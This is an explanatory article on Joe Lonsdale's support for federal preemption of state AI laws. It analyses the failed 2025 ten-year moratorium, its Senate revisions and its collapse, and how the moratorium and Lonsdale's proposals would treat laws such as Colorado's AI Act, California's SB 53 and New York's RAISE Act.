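# Joe Lonsdale's support for federal preemption of state AI laws

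## What the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have done

Joe Lonsdale, an American technology investor, argues that Congress should override most state laws on artificial intelligence. In a June 2025 essay, he defended a provision of the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and is a founding partner of the venture capital firm 8VC. He has interests on both sides of the question, since he invests in the kind of company that state AI laws regulate and chairs the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose work consists largely of persuading state legislatures to pass laws.

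Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute, and states had been passing their own laws. By late June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures that year, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that many differing state laws apply to one company at once.

### Preemption and its kinds

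Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from enforcing them. Courts can also infer preemption, either from a conflict between federal and state law or from a federal scheme so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate, which is called field preemption. Even field preemption tends to be narrow. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that courts read the Atomic Energy Act as barring state rules on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but left many other state laws about those plants in place.

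The argument over AI runs together three policies that have very different results.

- **A national standard that replaces state rules.** Federal law on medical devices works this way: a state may not set a requirement that differs from the federal one, and a large body of federal regulation stands in its place.
- **A federal minimum that states may exceed.** The Clean Air Act sets a baseline for pollution and lets states go further. California used that freedom to write stricter vehicle rules, which more than a dozen other states copied.
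- **A moratorium.** It removes state rules for a fixed period and puts nothing in their place.

People disagree about whether a moratorium counts as preemption. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025) reserves the term for federal statutes that replace state ones and says a moratorium merely pauses state authority. It was written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the provision. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), a guide by two of the provision's supporters, calls it express preemption. The guide is right as a matter of law, since a federal statute that forbids enforcement of a state law displaces that law for as long as the statute lasts. But Alvarez's distinction reflects what most people care about, which is whether any rule is left.

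Congress has previously overridden state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while the federal government was cutting its own rules on the same matters. Bullock objects to the breadth of the 2025 provision. The moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI, whereas the 1978 law did not affect state rules on lost luggage, airport zoning or pilots' licences.

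### The House text

The moratorium began as a few paragraphs in H.R. 1, the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. In the version on the U.S. Congress website, section 43201(c) would have barred states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* records that the House added the interstate-commerce phrase, and an exemption for criminal penalties, shortly before passing the bill.

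The moratorium defined an AI system broadly, as any hardware, data system or other tool that ran even partly on AI. It also defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition would have covered a credit score, as well as an insurer's pricing formula that people wouldn't ordinarily call AI.

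States could still have passed any AI law under the moratorium, which restricted only enforcement. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a memorandum that legislatures were unlikely to do so (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). States could also have enforced any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty", and laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. Requirements under "a generally applicable law" were also exempt if the state imposed them in the same way on other systems that do comparable work.

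Supporters made the protection for general laws sound more certain than it was. Frazier and Thierer present each exception as sufficient by itself, so that an ordinary consumer-protection statute survives if it treats AI and its alternatives alike. But the bill joined the conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a non-criminal law had to promote AI, avoid singling it out, and charge no unequal fees, and an ordinary consumer-protection statute does not exist to promote AI. Such a statute might well have survived anyway, though the state would have had a good argument in court rather than a plain exemption. A law against deceptive selling arguably does not regulate AI at all, and courts often resolve doubts about preemption in favour of the states, though lawyers dispute whether they should do so when the statute preempts expressly.

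Frazier and Thierer also advised states to write laws that would avoid the ban. For example, a legislature worried about AI-driven discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making in lending. But the bill's definitions put automated decision systems under the ban alongside AI, so such a law might still have been blocked. A law covering every lending decision, including those made by loan officers, would have been safer.

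Cantwell's memorandum lists laws she expected the moratorium to block, including Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that certain businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, California's rules on disclosing training data, and bans in Colorado and several cities on software that sets rents. Cantwell opposed the moratorium, but she noted which entries were doubtful, among them Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a performer's voice from imitation. Because the moratorium exempted criminal laws, a prosecutor could still have charged someone who spread an AI-made sexual image of a real person, but the person in the image might have lost the right to sue under a civil law written for such images.

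### The first reactions

On 3 June, a bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers wrote to both chambers of Congress to oppose the provision. National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025) reprinted passages in which they argued that it would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states" and wipe out laws already in force on consumer transparency, health care, government purchasing and artists' rights. State legislators had an interest in defending their own powers, so the letter is more useful as evidence that opposition crossed party lines. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, later signed their own letter against the provision as well.

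Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a pause of several years to give Congress time to write a national policy, although he had signed his state's AI act into law. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article in favour of the provision, quotes his office as saying that the best course would be "a strong national policy governing AI consumer protection that supersedes state law". The bill contained a moratorium but no such policy.

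### The Senate's broadband condition

The House text had a procedural problem in the Senate. It was part of a reconciliation bill, a type of tax and spending bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from reconciliation bills if they don't affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, but that money had nothing to do with the states.

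Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a new version on 5 June. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces it in full. Cruz moved the moratorium into the statute behind the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places without them. The new version gave the programme another $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. One subsection provided that "no amounts made available to carry out this section may be obligated" to a state out of compliance. The next repeated the ten-year ban almost word for word.

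Because the June text repeated the ban in its own subsection, Alvarez reads it as binding every state, whether or not the state accepted any of the money. The text also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, so on her reading Utah might have been unable to enforce a new law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The Senate text did list the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, as an example of a generally applicable law, so a state court could more safely have continued to hear ordinary negligence claims.

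Cruz published another revision on 25 June, after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, raised concerns. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the grants.

Under a direct ban, a state has no choice, and a company that faces the state law can plead the federal statute as a defence. A condition on a grant is legally different because the state's law stays valid, and the state can keep it by giving up the money. Congress has wide power to set such conditions, but the Supreme Court has limited it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten a state's existing Medicaid money to make it accept an expansion of the programme, because a threat that large left the state no real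 choice.

The amount of money at stake therefore mattered legally as well as politically, and Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about it. Cruz described the pause as voluntary, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported, and said it applied only to states that took a share of the new $500 million. Cantwell answered in a second memorandum, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that it applied to all $42.45 billion in the programme. She argued that the federal government had committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cable. She said the new text barred them from doing so until they certified compliance, and gave the agency that runs BEAD a new power to take money back and reissue it with the moratorium attached. In her example,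 Utah would have put its existing $317 million at risk without asking for any new money.

Her reading was an opponent's, but it had support in the programme's practice. States could not draw most of their original funds without the agency's approval, and Tech Policy Press' *Senate may force states to choose between AI oversight and universal broadband* noted that the agency already attached new terms when it gave approval. The two readings describe almost different policies. If Cruz was right, the average state could have kept every AI law on its books by turning down about $10 million. If Cantwell was right, the price was its whole broadband plan, and the word "voluntary" meant little. (Even then the comparison with 2012 is loose, since Medicaid is a vastly larger part of a state's budget.)

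### The five-year compromise and its collapse

By late June, the count in the Senate was close. Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the provision, opponents would need four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to remove it.

That made Blackburn's support worth seeking, and at the end of the month she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the ten years to five and exempted more kinds of state law. The key clause appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*, a press release critical of the amendment. The clause exempted generally applicable laws, and explicitly included laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use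 of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Tennessee, with its music industry and its ELVIS Act, had an obvious interest in the last of these. But to qualify for the exemption, a state law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

Cantwell objected to the "undue burden" language. She predicted that social media companies would invoke it against the lawsuits that states, school districts and parents had brought over harm to children, and that the plaintiffs would have to prove there was no undue burden. The clause as she quoted it does not assign the burden of proof, so her second prediction is an inference. The first is hard to dismiss, because the drafters had given every defendant a new argument and left the courts to decide what the language meant. Her other example was robocalls. Arkansas has restricted automatic telephone dialling for marketing since 1981. Such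 a law treats a machine differently from a human caller, so it is not generally applicable, and under the compromise a state might have lost the power to enforce it.

The deal collapsed when Blackburn withdrew and joined the Democrats on an amendment to remove the measure, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The operative text of the amendment, from Blackburn and Cantwell, was "Strike section 40012". The Senate adopted it on 1 July during a 27-hour session of votes. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision. President Trump signed the rest of the bill into law on 4 July.

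### Reading the 99–1 vote

The 99–1 vote to remove the provision makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Less than a week earlier, the outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision was probably going to fail, so few senators had a reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure. Even Cruz, who wrote the provision, urged the Senate to remove it and voted to do so.

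The vote left the question of federal preemption largely unsettled. In a statement printed in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, Blackburn argued that states must stay free to protect their citizens "Until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act". She objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed a federal law, which it might never do. Cantwell, also on the winning side, said the result would let senators work on a federal framework. Alvarez, who had reason to claim a decisive win, concedes that the moratorium failed because of careless drafting and the awkward workarounds that reconciliation required, rather than because nearly all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

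The Senate did not vote on a national standard that day, but the result still gives supporters such as Lonsdale reason for concern. Reconciliation was the moratorium's easiest route through the Senate because it required only a simple majority, and the moratorium failed to win one. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes, which by Bullock's count meant winning seven Democrats. Reconciliation also made it hard to offer those Democrats anything, because the Byrd rule that threatened the moratorium would have threatened a set of federal safety rules for the same reason.

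## What Lonsdale would take from the states and what he would leave them

In February 2025, about four months before he endorsed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, Lonsdale was still asking state legislators to hold back voluntarily.

### From advice to the states to a federal ban

He made the request in a Fox News essay (2025), published as Vice President JD Vance was leaving an AI summit in Paris. Lonsdale complained that several states, including Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado, had near-identical bills built on vague ideas such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk" systems. He wanted "targeted, minimal interventions — if any at all", and did not ask Congress for anything. Defamation, fraud and revenge porn were already illegal, he wrote, and a state that found a gap in its criminal code could fill it without creating a new agency.

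The Cicero Institute was giving legislators much the same advice. Its *Guiding Principles for State AI Policy* warns that federal oversight "risks overreach" and that a patchwork of state rules would deter innovation. It advises states to avoid the patchwork through self-restraint. Legislatures should rely on existing law first, repeal old rules that get in the way of AI, avoid giving agencies broad powers, and provide legal recourse "only when actual injuries occur". Its examples of bad policy include licences for basic uses of AI and extensive testing before deployment. These are the institute's words, not Lonsdale's, though his Fox essay takes a similar position.

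Two of the institute's staff turned the principles into a model state bill, the AI Innovation and Child Protection Act, which *Rejecting AI Planning* (Jones and Meier, 2025) prints with a commentary. Under section 5, agency rules could regulate, test or assess only what an AI system produces. They could not require a review of source code, models, algorithms or training data before deployment. An agency could write a rule specifically about AI only if the legislature had expressly told it to address a particular harm, and the rule would have to be the least restrictive one available. Emergency rules would lapse unless the legislature ratified them at its next session.

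The rest of the bill would make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes without consent or to use AI to generate child sexual abuse material. It would also punish anyone who knowingly builds an application specifically designed to produce such material or to promote self-harm, but not a developer whose product does so only because of a user's prompts. Victims of most of these offences could sue for damages.

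The model bill restricts state agencies but not the legislature, so a state that adopted it could still pass a strict AI statute the following year. The moratorium would have bound the legislature too, and Lonsdale accepted that in June. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, he called himself "generally wary of increased power in D.C." and disclaimed total faith in the wisdom of Congress, but judged a state-by-state system worse. The essay can be dated between 5 June, when Cruz released the text it credits to him, and the Senate vote of 1 July. Lonsdale's *Sitemap* (2025), an index of his blog posts for the year, fits those dates because it lists the essay a few entries before an interview with the White House budget director about the finished bill.

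In both his February and June essays, Lonsdale wants few rules written specially for AI, and wants those few to punish definite harms. In February he was offering advice, which a legislator in Austin could ignore. By June he wanted Congress to forbid legislators from ignoring it, or at least to make doing so expensive, a large change for a man who distrusts Washington. He does not explain the switch, but advice was not stopping the bills. Jones and Meier cited a count of more than 700 across 45 states, and by June Lonsdale put the past year's number above 1,000.

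He also stayed involved in state policy. A note under the June essay says the institute was advising state lawmakers on their draft AI bills. According to Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism*, he was promoting legislation in 2026 for health care "sandboxes," which let companies try out AI products under relaxed rules. The institute's principles had recommended sandboxes to the states a year earlier.

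The June essay presents the choice as one between a patchwork and "a coherent national standard", although the provision it defends contained no standard. Late in 2025 Lonsdale moved closer to supporting one. He interviewed Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, at a Cicero Institute awards event. In his notes to *Inside the White House and the AI Race*, Lonsdale writes that Kratsios argued for a federal AI standard, and he calls the country lucky to have leaders like Kratsios. There he approves of Kratsios's case rather than making his own, and he doesn't say what the standard would contain.

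### The line between outcomes and "the math"

In the June essay, Lonsdale says states would keep "the usual avenues", by which he means their criminal and civil codes. They could prosecute crimes and create new grounds for lawsuits, including for wrongs that AI has made possible. He would generally keep "outcome based" laws, but he opposes "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI".

Some cases are easy. A state can prosecute a swindler for fraud if he clones someone's voice to get money from that person's grandmother, whatever software he used. But Lonsdale would have Congress block a state law restricting the data developers may use to train a model, because it would regulate the maths.

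Much AI law fits neither description. A rule that an insurer must tell customers when software has set their premium applies whether or not anyone has been harmed, and it doesn't regulate the model's design. Lonsdale doesn't address such rules directly. But he mentions criminal, civil and regulatory codes when he describes how states may differ, and leaves out the regulatory codes when he lists what states would keep. The omission, together with the Fox essay's attack on bills that mostly concern how businesses use AI, suggests that he would preempt rules of this kind when a state writes them specifically for AI.

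Civil claims cause the opposite difficulty, because they can reach a model's design. In a product liability case, a court may ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design, which for an AI product means examining how the company trained and tested it. The Cicero principles keep product liability and even invite legislatures to fill gaps in it. A developer that loses such a case will probably change its model, much as it would under a regulation. So the line makes most sense if it depends on timing, with a state allowed to hold a developer to account for a bad model after it injures someone, but not to inspect or correct the model beforehand.

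The moratorium's main exemption for ordinary state law depended on whether a law was "generally applicable", whereas Lonsdale's test was whether it regulated outcomes or process. Experts barely agree on what "generally applicable" means, according to the legal research institute LawAI. Its *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds only that such a law certainly does not single out AI. For example, a law against using AI to generate abusive images punishes an outcome but singles out AI, while a rule that every lender must document how it reaches decisions is general but concerns process. Lonsdale's assurance that outcome-based laws would survive therefore describes the policy he wanted better than the bill itself.

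Both federal texts might have blocked parts of the model bill from Lonsdale's own institute. It would make building an app to promote self-harm a crime, in a provision that mentions AI. The House text would have left that crime in place, though perhaps not the victim's right to sue, and Cruz's text of 5 June might have blocked both. Yet Lonsdale wrote that nothing in the bill would limit the states' power to prosecute crimes or create causes of action that arise from AI.

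A later proposal, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, came closer to Lonsdale's wording. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Four state laws

The line and the moratorium agree on some of the four statutes in the table and differ on others. The last two columns refer to the House text and the five-year compromise between Blackburn and Cruz.

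| Law | Main requirement | Lonsdale's line | House text | Blackburn–Cruz text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee, 2024) | Consent for the use of a person's voice or likeness | State keeps it | Might block it | Exempts it, barring an "undue" burden |
| AI Act (Colorado, 2024) | Care against discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | State loses it | Blocks it | Probably blocks it |
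| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Safety disclosures by frontier developers | State probably loses it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety disclosures by frontier developers | State probably loses it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

Lonsdale himself cites Tennessee's **ELVIS Act** as an example. The state already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The act added the voice, including a simulated one, and lets people sue over misuse. Those provisions fit his "outcome based" category well, but the act also regulates a tool, because it imposes liability on anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Lonsdale would presumably accept that rule, since it resembles the institute's proposed crime of building apps for abuse. If so, "outcome based" is too narrow a description of what he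 would leave to the states.

Lonsdale also wrote that Congress had updated the bill's language to make clear that it would not interfere with the ELVIS Act. Neither the House text nor Cruz's text of 5 June mentions voices or likenesses, but the Blackburn–Cruz amendment does. That amendment came from a short-lived deal at the end of June, so if Lonsdale wrote after the deal, he was right about that draft. He left out its "undue burden" condition, which would have applied to the ELVIS Act too.

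**Colorado's AI Act**, which Polis signed in May 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions such as those about employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Under the 2024 version, developers and the businesses that use their systems must take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. An employer that screens applicants with AI, for instance, must assess the system's effects, tell applicants about it, give reasons for a rejection and offer an appeal. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and an April 2026 webinar from the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) covered what a White House framework for AI legislation could mean for Colorado and other states. The 2024 version is the right one for testing the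 moratorium because it was the enacted law when Lonsdale and the Senate took up the question.

Lonsdale plainly thinks the act fails his test, since Colorado is one of the states he criticised in February. A defender could argue that it passes, because discrimination is an outcome and the act doesn't prescribe how to build a model. Lonsdale seems to object to duties that begin before anyone has shown an injury. He would leave a rejected applicant to sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she may not know that software scored her, or why it scored her badly. Colorado's notices would give her the facts she needs to bring the kind of claim he favours, and a state that kept only his after-the-fact remedies would need another way to provide them.

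The House text would have blocked Colorado's act, as predicted in Cantwell's memorandum. Colorado could have argued that the act was exempt under the Blackburn–Cruz amendment, because the amendment exempted laws on deceptive practices and the act treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. That argument looks weak because the act is entirely about AI.

**SB 53**, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within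 15 days, and the act protects employee whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't require any California official to approve a model or read its code, so it would satisfy the Cicero model bill on that point, since the bill is against review before deployment. But SB 53 would fail the bill's requirement that rules concern only what AI systems produce, because a safety framework describes a company's internal practices. Lonsdale's phrase about "the math" does little to show whether he would accept SB 53, since a company can comply without changing its training code. His preference for outcome-based laws is more informative, and it suggests he would object to SB 53, because the law applies whether or not a model has hurt anyone.

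**The RAISE Act** began as a stricter bill. The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an interview with its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, introduces it as a minimum standard for safety practices at large developers. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban applies before a model has caused any harm, and it goes well beyond anything Lonsdale would leave to a state. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December, and the result is much closer to California's law. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that, from January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

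The California and New York statutes were not yet law when Lonsdale wrote his June essay. The House text would have blocked them anyway, because its ban also covered future state laws. Both statutes single out AI, so neither is generally applicable.

### The federal rules he would accept

Since the moratorium's defeat, Lonsdale has named, mostly on television, a few federal rules for developers that he would accept. According to second-hand summaries of a CNBC appearance in late 2025, he supported transparency requirements for the very largest models, including disclosure about their ideological training, meaning how a developer shapes a model's answers on political questions.

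Lonsdale discussed the subject again on CNBC on 5 May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering an executive order to set up a formal government review of new AI models. Fortune's *Trump may seek to review AI models before launch* (2026) called the plan a complete reversal of the administration's hands-off approach. Lonsdale is reported to have accepted a narrow review on security grounds but opposed an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. A profile published with *Joe Lonsdale on SpaceX* (2026), a transcript of another CNBC interview, says he worries about the review being politicised and favours a limited, targeted national approach. The profile is an automated digest of his appearances, so it is better evidence of his general position than of his exact words.

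He has also asked for checks on the government's own use of AI. In a 2026 interview with Bair, *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, he called AI "a potentially authoritarian technology in the wrong hands" and wanted officials' use of it to be subject to audits they could not escape. Such audits would presumably reach agencies that buy Palantir's software. But they would place no duty on companies that train models, so they would not fill the gap that preemption would leave.

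Lonsdale's transparency rule resembles the state laws he would probably preempt. SB 53 and RAISE also target the largest developers and rely mainly on disclosure, and neither creates an approval process like the one for drugs. But the state laws require companies to disclose how they guard against catastrophe, while Lonsdale's known request concerns political slant, which neither law covers. He is also not on record as wanting the states' deadlines for reporting incidents or California's whistleblower protections. Under a federal law limited to what he has named, the public would therefore learn more about a model's politics than under SB 53, but perhaps much less about its dangers.

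Lonsdale has a financial stake in how such a rule turns out. He said on CNBC in June 2026 that he had invested in SpaceX and Anthropic, and Anthropic is a frontier developer subject to SB 53. It is hard to infer much from this stake, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Lonsdale would let the federal government go further on security review than California has. SB 53 does not give any official the power to examine a model before release, and the Cicero Institute's model bill would deny that power to every agency in a state that adopted it. Allowing federal review while barring state review is consistent if the objection is to fifty separate reviewers, each with its own demands. Federal review is harder to reconcile with the institute's principles, which list extensive testing before deployment as a mistake in itself.

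## His arguments for preemption and the objections to them

Lonsdale gives five reasons for letting Congress override the states, most of them in his June 2025 essay. They concern the Constitution, the history of the internet, the cost to startups, competition with China, and the groups behind the state bills.

### The commerce power

Lonsdale argues that Congress may set the rules for a single national AI market because Article I lets it regulate commerce among the states, and companies sell AI across state lines. He concludes that the Constitution is "clearly on our side".

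Lonsdale's claim that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws is well supported. The Supreme Court has let Congress prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for their own use, and regulating a model that a Californian company sells in every state is much easier to justify. But having the power doesn't mean Congress should use it, so the case for preemption depends on his other four arguments. Congress could take over the regulation of insurance on the same grounds, yet it has mostly left that to the states since 1945.

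Some opponents of the moratorium did say that the Constitution barred Congress from acting, at least in that way. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. The Supreme Court has drawn from it a rule against "commandeering", under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one. The Court used this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) to strike down a federal statute that forbade states to legalise sports betting. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the House text strained the limits of preemption because it excluded the states whether or not their laws conflicted with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, read the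 Court's decisions as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The House text restricted what states could enforce but didn't regulate AI companies.

The best reply is that the Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as an order to the states, yet the Court in *Murphy* treated it as valid preemption because in substance it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. A court could read an AI moratorium as giving developers a similar right. The comparison is imperfect, since airlines remained under federal safety rules, and nobody knows how the Court would have ruled. A national standard that put duties on companies would avoid most of the difficulty, so the Tenth Amendment is a much bigger problem for the provision Lonsdale defended than for the "coherent national standard" he says he wants.

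Lonsdale adds that states generally may not restrict commerce from other states. Courts already enforce that principle, and they can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that Congress shouldn't wait for the courts to act. He has a point, because courts seldom strike down laws on that ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farms in other states. If a state AI law is expensive to follow but treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, a company will usually need Congress to remove it.

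Thierer worries more that California or New York will set policy for the whole country, because companies find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere. California's car emission rules are the obvious comparison, but they rest on federal permission. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that California issued the first limits in the early 1960s, and that carmakers asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution and let only California apply for a waiver. The industry found it could accept two standards but not more. The comparison therefore supports a federal standard with a controlled exception, but it gives little support to a moratorium, since Congress had federal emission rules to replace the state ones.

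### The lesson of the internet

Lonsdale argues that the United States came to lead the internet because federal rules were light, and that it will also lead in AI if Congress takes the same approach. He says the country could not have tolerated an internet that was legal in South Dakota and illegal in North Dakota. No state has gone that far with AI. Colorado's act, for example, requires an employer to explain a rejection, but the software remains available in the state.

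Congress did override some state internet laws. Section 230, part of a 1996 telecommunications statute, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post and displaces conflicting state laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access, initially for three years. In 2003 Congress replaced most state laws on junk email with a federal one but left states free to punish deceptive messages. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, objects that the tax law is a poor parallel because it dealt with one narrow matter, while the moratorium covered a whole sector. The tax law still helps Lonsdale's case in one respect, because Congress put no federal tax in place of the state ones and later made the ban permanent.

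Outside those areas the states kept legislating. California began requiring companies to notify people of data breaches in 2003, and every other state eventually did the same. California also required commercial websites to post privacy policies from 2004, and Illinois restricted the collection of fingerprints and face scans in 2008. Google, Amazon and Facebook grew enormously under these laws. The United States also had deep capital markets, strong universities and a large domestic market, so it is hard to say how much of the companies' success came from light regulation of any kind.

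A defender can answer that Congress didn't need a general ban in the 1990s because the states weren't attempting much. Thierer makes a similar point when he says America avoided "50 State Computer Bureaus". That is a fair reading of the history, but the argument then depends on whether state AI laws are much more burdensome than state internet laws were.

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at a longer record, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found that Congress has usually preempted state technology law to stop conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to use federal expertise. It has seldom taken over a whole policy area, and it has typically supplied a federal rule in exchange. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers feared conflicting state labelling laws and asked Congress to step in. The first Bush administration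 was sceptical, and came round after legislators wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

Congress can override an outlier state quickly, as it did with Vermont. Less than a month after the state's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins stress that preemption took more than one outlier state. Experts also broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

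By these tests, they thought universal preemption of AI law was unnecessary in September 2025. Most of the 107 state AI laws passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states had acted against AI-generated sexual images, for instance, and 16 had set up bodies to study the technology. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers. They thought the case was stronger for federal rules on model development, which is a national industry with large economies of scale. That case has grown stronger since California and New York passed laws on frontier developers, although the two laws are more similar than conflicting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* draws a different lesson from the same laws. The most burdensome state proposals failed and moderate ones passed, so Congress could copy what worked.

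Critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, both national regulators, of slowing innovation. The preemption Lonsdale supports could carry a similar risk if it put AI under a federal agency. A company that dislikes Colorado's rules can still sell its product in Texas, but it could not avoid a federal agency's rules by selling in another state.

### Startups and the cost of many laws

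Lonsdale argues that complying with a law costs a startup nearly as much as a large company, so each new state law adds an expense that only large companies can easily afford. He concludes that state AI laws protect established firms, whatever their sponsors intend. This is a form of regulatory capture, and in his Fox News essay he cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation and benefit from it.

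Complying with many state laws can take a much larger share of a startup's revenue than of a large company's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states each have an AI law and that each law costs any company $100,000 a year in legal work. The total of $1 million is a quarter of the revenue of a startup with sales of $4 million, and 0.0005 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $200 billion. Even if the large company spent a hundred times as much because it sells more products, the cost would be only 0.05 per cent of its revenue.

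If the ten laws in the example were identical, the startup could do most of the work once. If they applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup would pay nothing, while its large competitor would still pay. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are limited in roughly this way.

Lonsdale anticipated the point about exemptions. In the Fox essay he wrote that "the compliance drag effectively cements the status quo" even if a bill exempts certain startups, but he didn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that a large customer that must comply may demand the same paperwork from its small suppliers. Another is that a growing company may hesitate to cross the revenue threshold at which the duties begin. Neither effect is likely to matter much to a startup with a hundredth of that revenue. His argument works better against the 2024 version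 of Colorado's act, which exempted some small businesses that use AI from some of its duties but had no similar exemption for small developers.

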